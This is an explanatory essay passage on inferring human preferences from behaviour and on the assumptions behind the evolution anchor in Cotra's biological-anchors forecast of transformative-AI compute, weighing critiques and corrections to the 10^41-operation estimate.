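The proof also shows that the program needs an assumption about how the woman's behaviour relates to what she wants. Asking her is not enough by itself, because her answers are also behaviour, and the program would have to assume that they are honest and well informed. One common assumption is that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. This narrows down the reward function, but it is false, because people's errors are often systematic. A program that relies on it will mistake a persistent bias for a preference.

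Another way to avoid the problem is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose very strong hand loses only if her opponent Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. She acts the same way in both cases but reasons differently, so someone who could read her thoughts could tell which goal she had, provided they knew which part of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

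People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would let a program work out the rest.

### Evolution as an upper estimate for AI

A well-known forecast relies on a generous assumption that is harder to defend. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of six biological estimates in the report adds up the activity of every nervous system since neurons first evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

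10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations a second = 10^41 operations.

The figure of 10^4 is a guess at how much computation a nematode's nervous system does, chosen because most animals in evolutionary history had very small brains. Natural selection produced human intelligence within 10^41 operations by blind trial and error. The argument is that engineers can search at least as efficiently, so the same number of operations should be enough for them.

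This argument is meant to show that a certain amount of a resource is enough, unlike a proof of impossibility. It would be valid if engineers with 10^41 operations could do everything evolution did and count on the same success.

#### The cost of a world

The first check is whether the grant only adds options. Engineers can use methods that evolution couldn't, but they may lack one that it had. Every animal was tested by living in a real physical world, which required no computation. Engineers who wanted to repeat the process on a computer would have to simulate that world as well.

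Estimates of the extra computation needed to simulate an environment vary widely. Ahuja and Schmidt report calculations by the forecaster Nuño Sempere for a world like the video game *Minecraft* and for a detailed model of the atmosphere. Running either for 10^16 seconds would increase the total by at most a few trillionths, but all 10^21 animals would share that one world. If each animal needed its own copy of the game, at 5 × 10^11 operations a second, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 operations. Another critic proposed simulating every atom and arrived at 10^60.

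Shulman and Bostrom had already replied in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that engineers would hardly need to copy nature so closely. An artificial environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a realistic one, and many AI programs learn in simple games or in mathematics. Language models have strengthened this reply because they acquired broad abilities mainly from stored text. The reply is a good reason to expect that little computation is needed, but it relies on evidence about AI rather than on the neuron count.

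#### One success among many planets

The second check is whether the problem is still the same. Intelligence had to evolve only once, on any planet, while engineers want a method they can rely on. Also, anyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors. If the second possibility is true, engineers who reran evolution with 10^41 operations would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

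Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own existence. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, and it is equally likely that intelligence evolves on all of them or on exactly one. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers. If "observers" means intelligent beings, they all live on planets where intelligence evolved, so the odds stay even. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes it 1,000 times as likely that intelligence evolves on all the planets as on only one. This would rescue the argument, but Shulman and Bostrom point out a strange consequence. Anyone who thought there was any chance of a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves would have to become certain of it.

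Evidence from other species is less affected by this dispute. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved complex memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently. Our existence did not guarantee that these steps would happen more than once, so they probably did not require extraordinary luck. But the common ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once on Earth, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

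Ahuja and Schmidt report researcher Ege Erdil's estimate that allowing for luck would multiply the requirement by up to a million. No correction would be needed if the abilities that matter all evolved within the last ten million years. Both conclusions depend on a particular model of how often civilizations arise.

#### The remaining checks

The argument does better on the check of who else receives what the assumption grants. Our ancestors evolved alongside competitors, predators and prey that were also improving, and the total includes the nervous systems of all these animals. The argument also passes the check on limits, because the total, 10^41, is finite.

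The check on combining grants exposes another gap. Cotra combined evolution's computation with the algorithms of 2020 and as much training data as they could use. But evolution searched over brain designs, and the critic Jennifer Lin argues that this covered a much larger range of designs than the algorithms of 2020 did. The computation was enough for evolution's search, but that doesn't show it would be enough for a different one. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued that no amount of computing power would have turned the chatbots of the 1960s into modern language models. Defenders answered that researchers tend to find better algorithms soon after they get more computing power. If so, the lack of a suitable algorithm would not delay them for long.

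Other errors make the estimate too high. Much of evolution had little to do with intelligence, including the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it repeatedly produced mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid this waste, but they could not say whether doing so would lower the estimate by five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude. The table shows how each correction alone changes the original figure.

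| Correction | Operations |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| One simulated world for all the animals | 10^41 |
| A separate game world for each animal | 5 × 10^48 |
| A simulation of every atom | 10^60 |
| A million attempts for each success | 10^47 |
| A search 10^5 to 10^25 times as efficient | 10^36 to 10^16 |

Ahuja and Schmidt also made an estimate by converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun to operations at the efficiency of a human body, which gave about 2 × 10^40. This is reassuringly close to 10^41 and is a kind of robustness analysis. But as they acknowledge, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so this method shares the original's main flaw.

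### What remains of the estimate

Supporters of the forecast conceded much of this. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough bounds. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only 10 percent of the weight in the forecast. The forecast also rested on a modest claim, that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, given the methods of 2020, unlimited data, and an amount of computation between that of one human lifetime and that of evolution.

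The argument from evolution supports a conditional claim. About 10^41 operations would probably be enough to produce human-level intelligence if human intelligence did not depend on extraordinary luck, if engineers can find a training environment that takes little computation to run compared with the neurons, and if their algorithms search at least as well as natural selection did. Each condition is plausible, but the count of neurons supports none of them. Calling 10^41 an upper bound without stating these conditions makes it look much firmer than it is.

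Cotra's forecast as a whole put the most likely dates around the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits the report with predicting the AI boom but writes that those dates no longer seem plausible. By then, most estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and several forecasters shortened their timelines later that year.

This doesn't count against the evolution estimate, which is an upper estimate and so allows for success with much less computation. If engineers build transformative AI with a small fraction of 10^41 operations, then 10^41 will have been enough, even though the argument for that conclusion has gaps. But the estimate will have been little help in predicting the date. Ahuja and Schmidt already thought in 2023 that trends in the abilities of real systems had made the biological estimates less informative.
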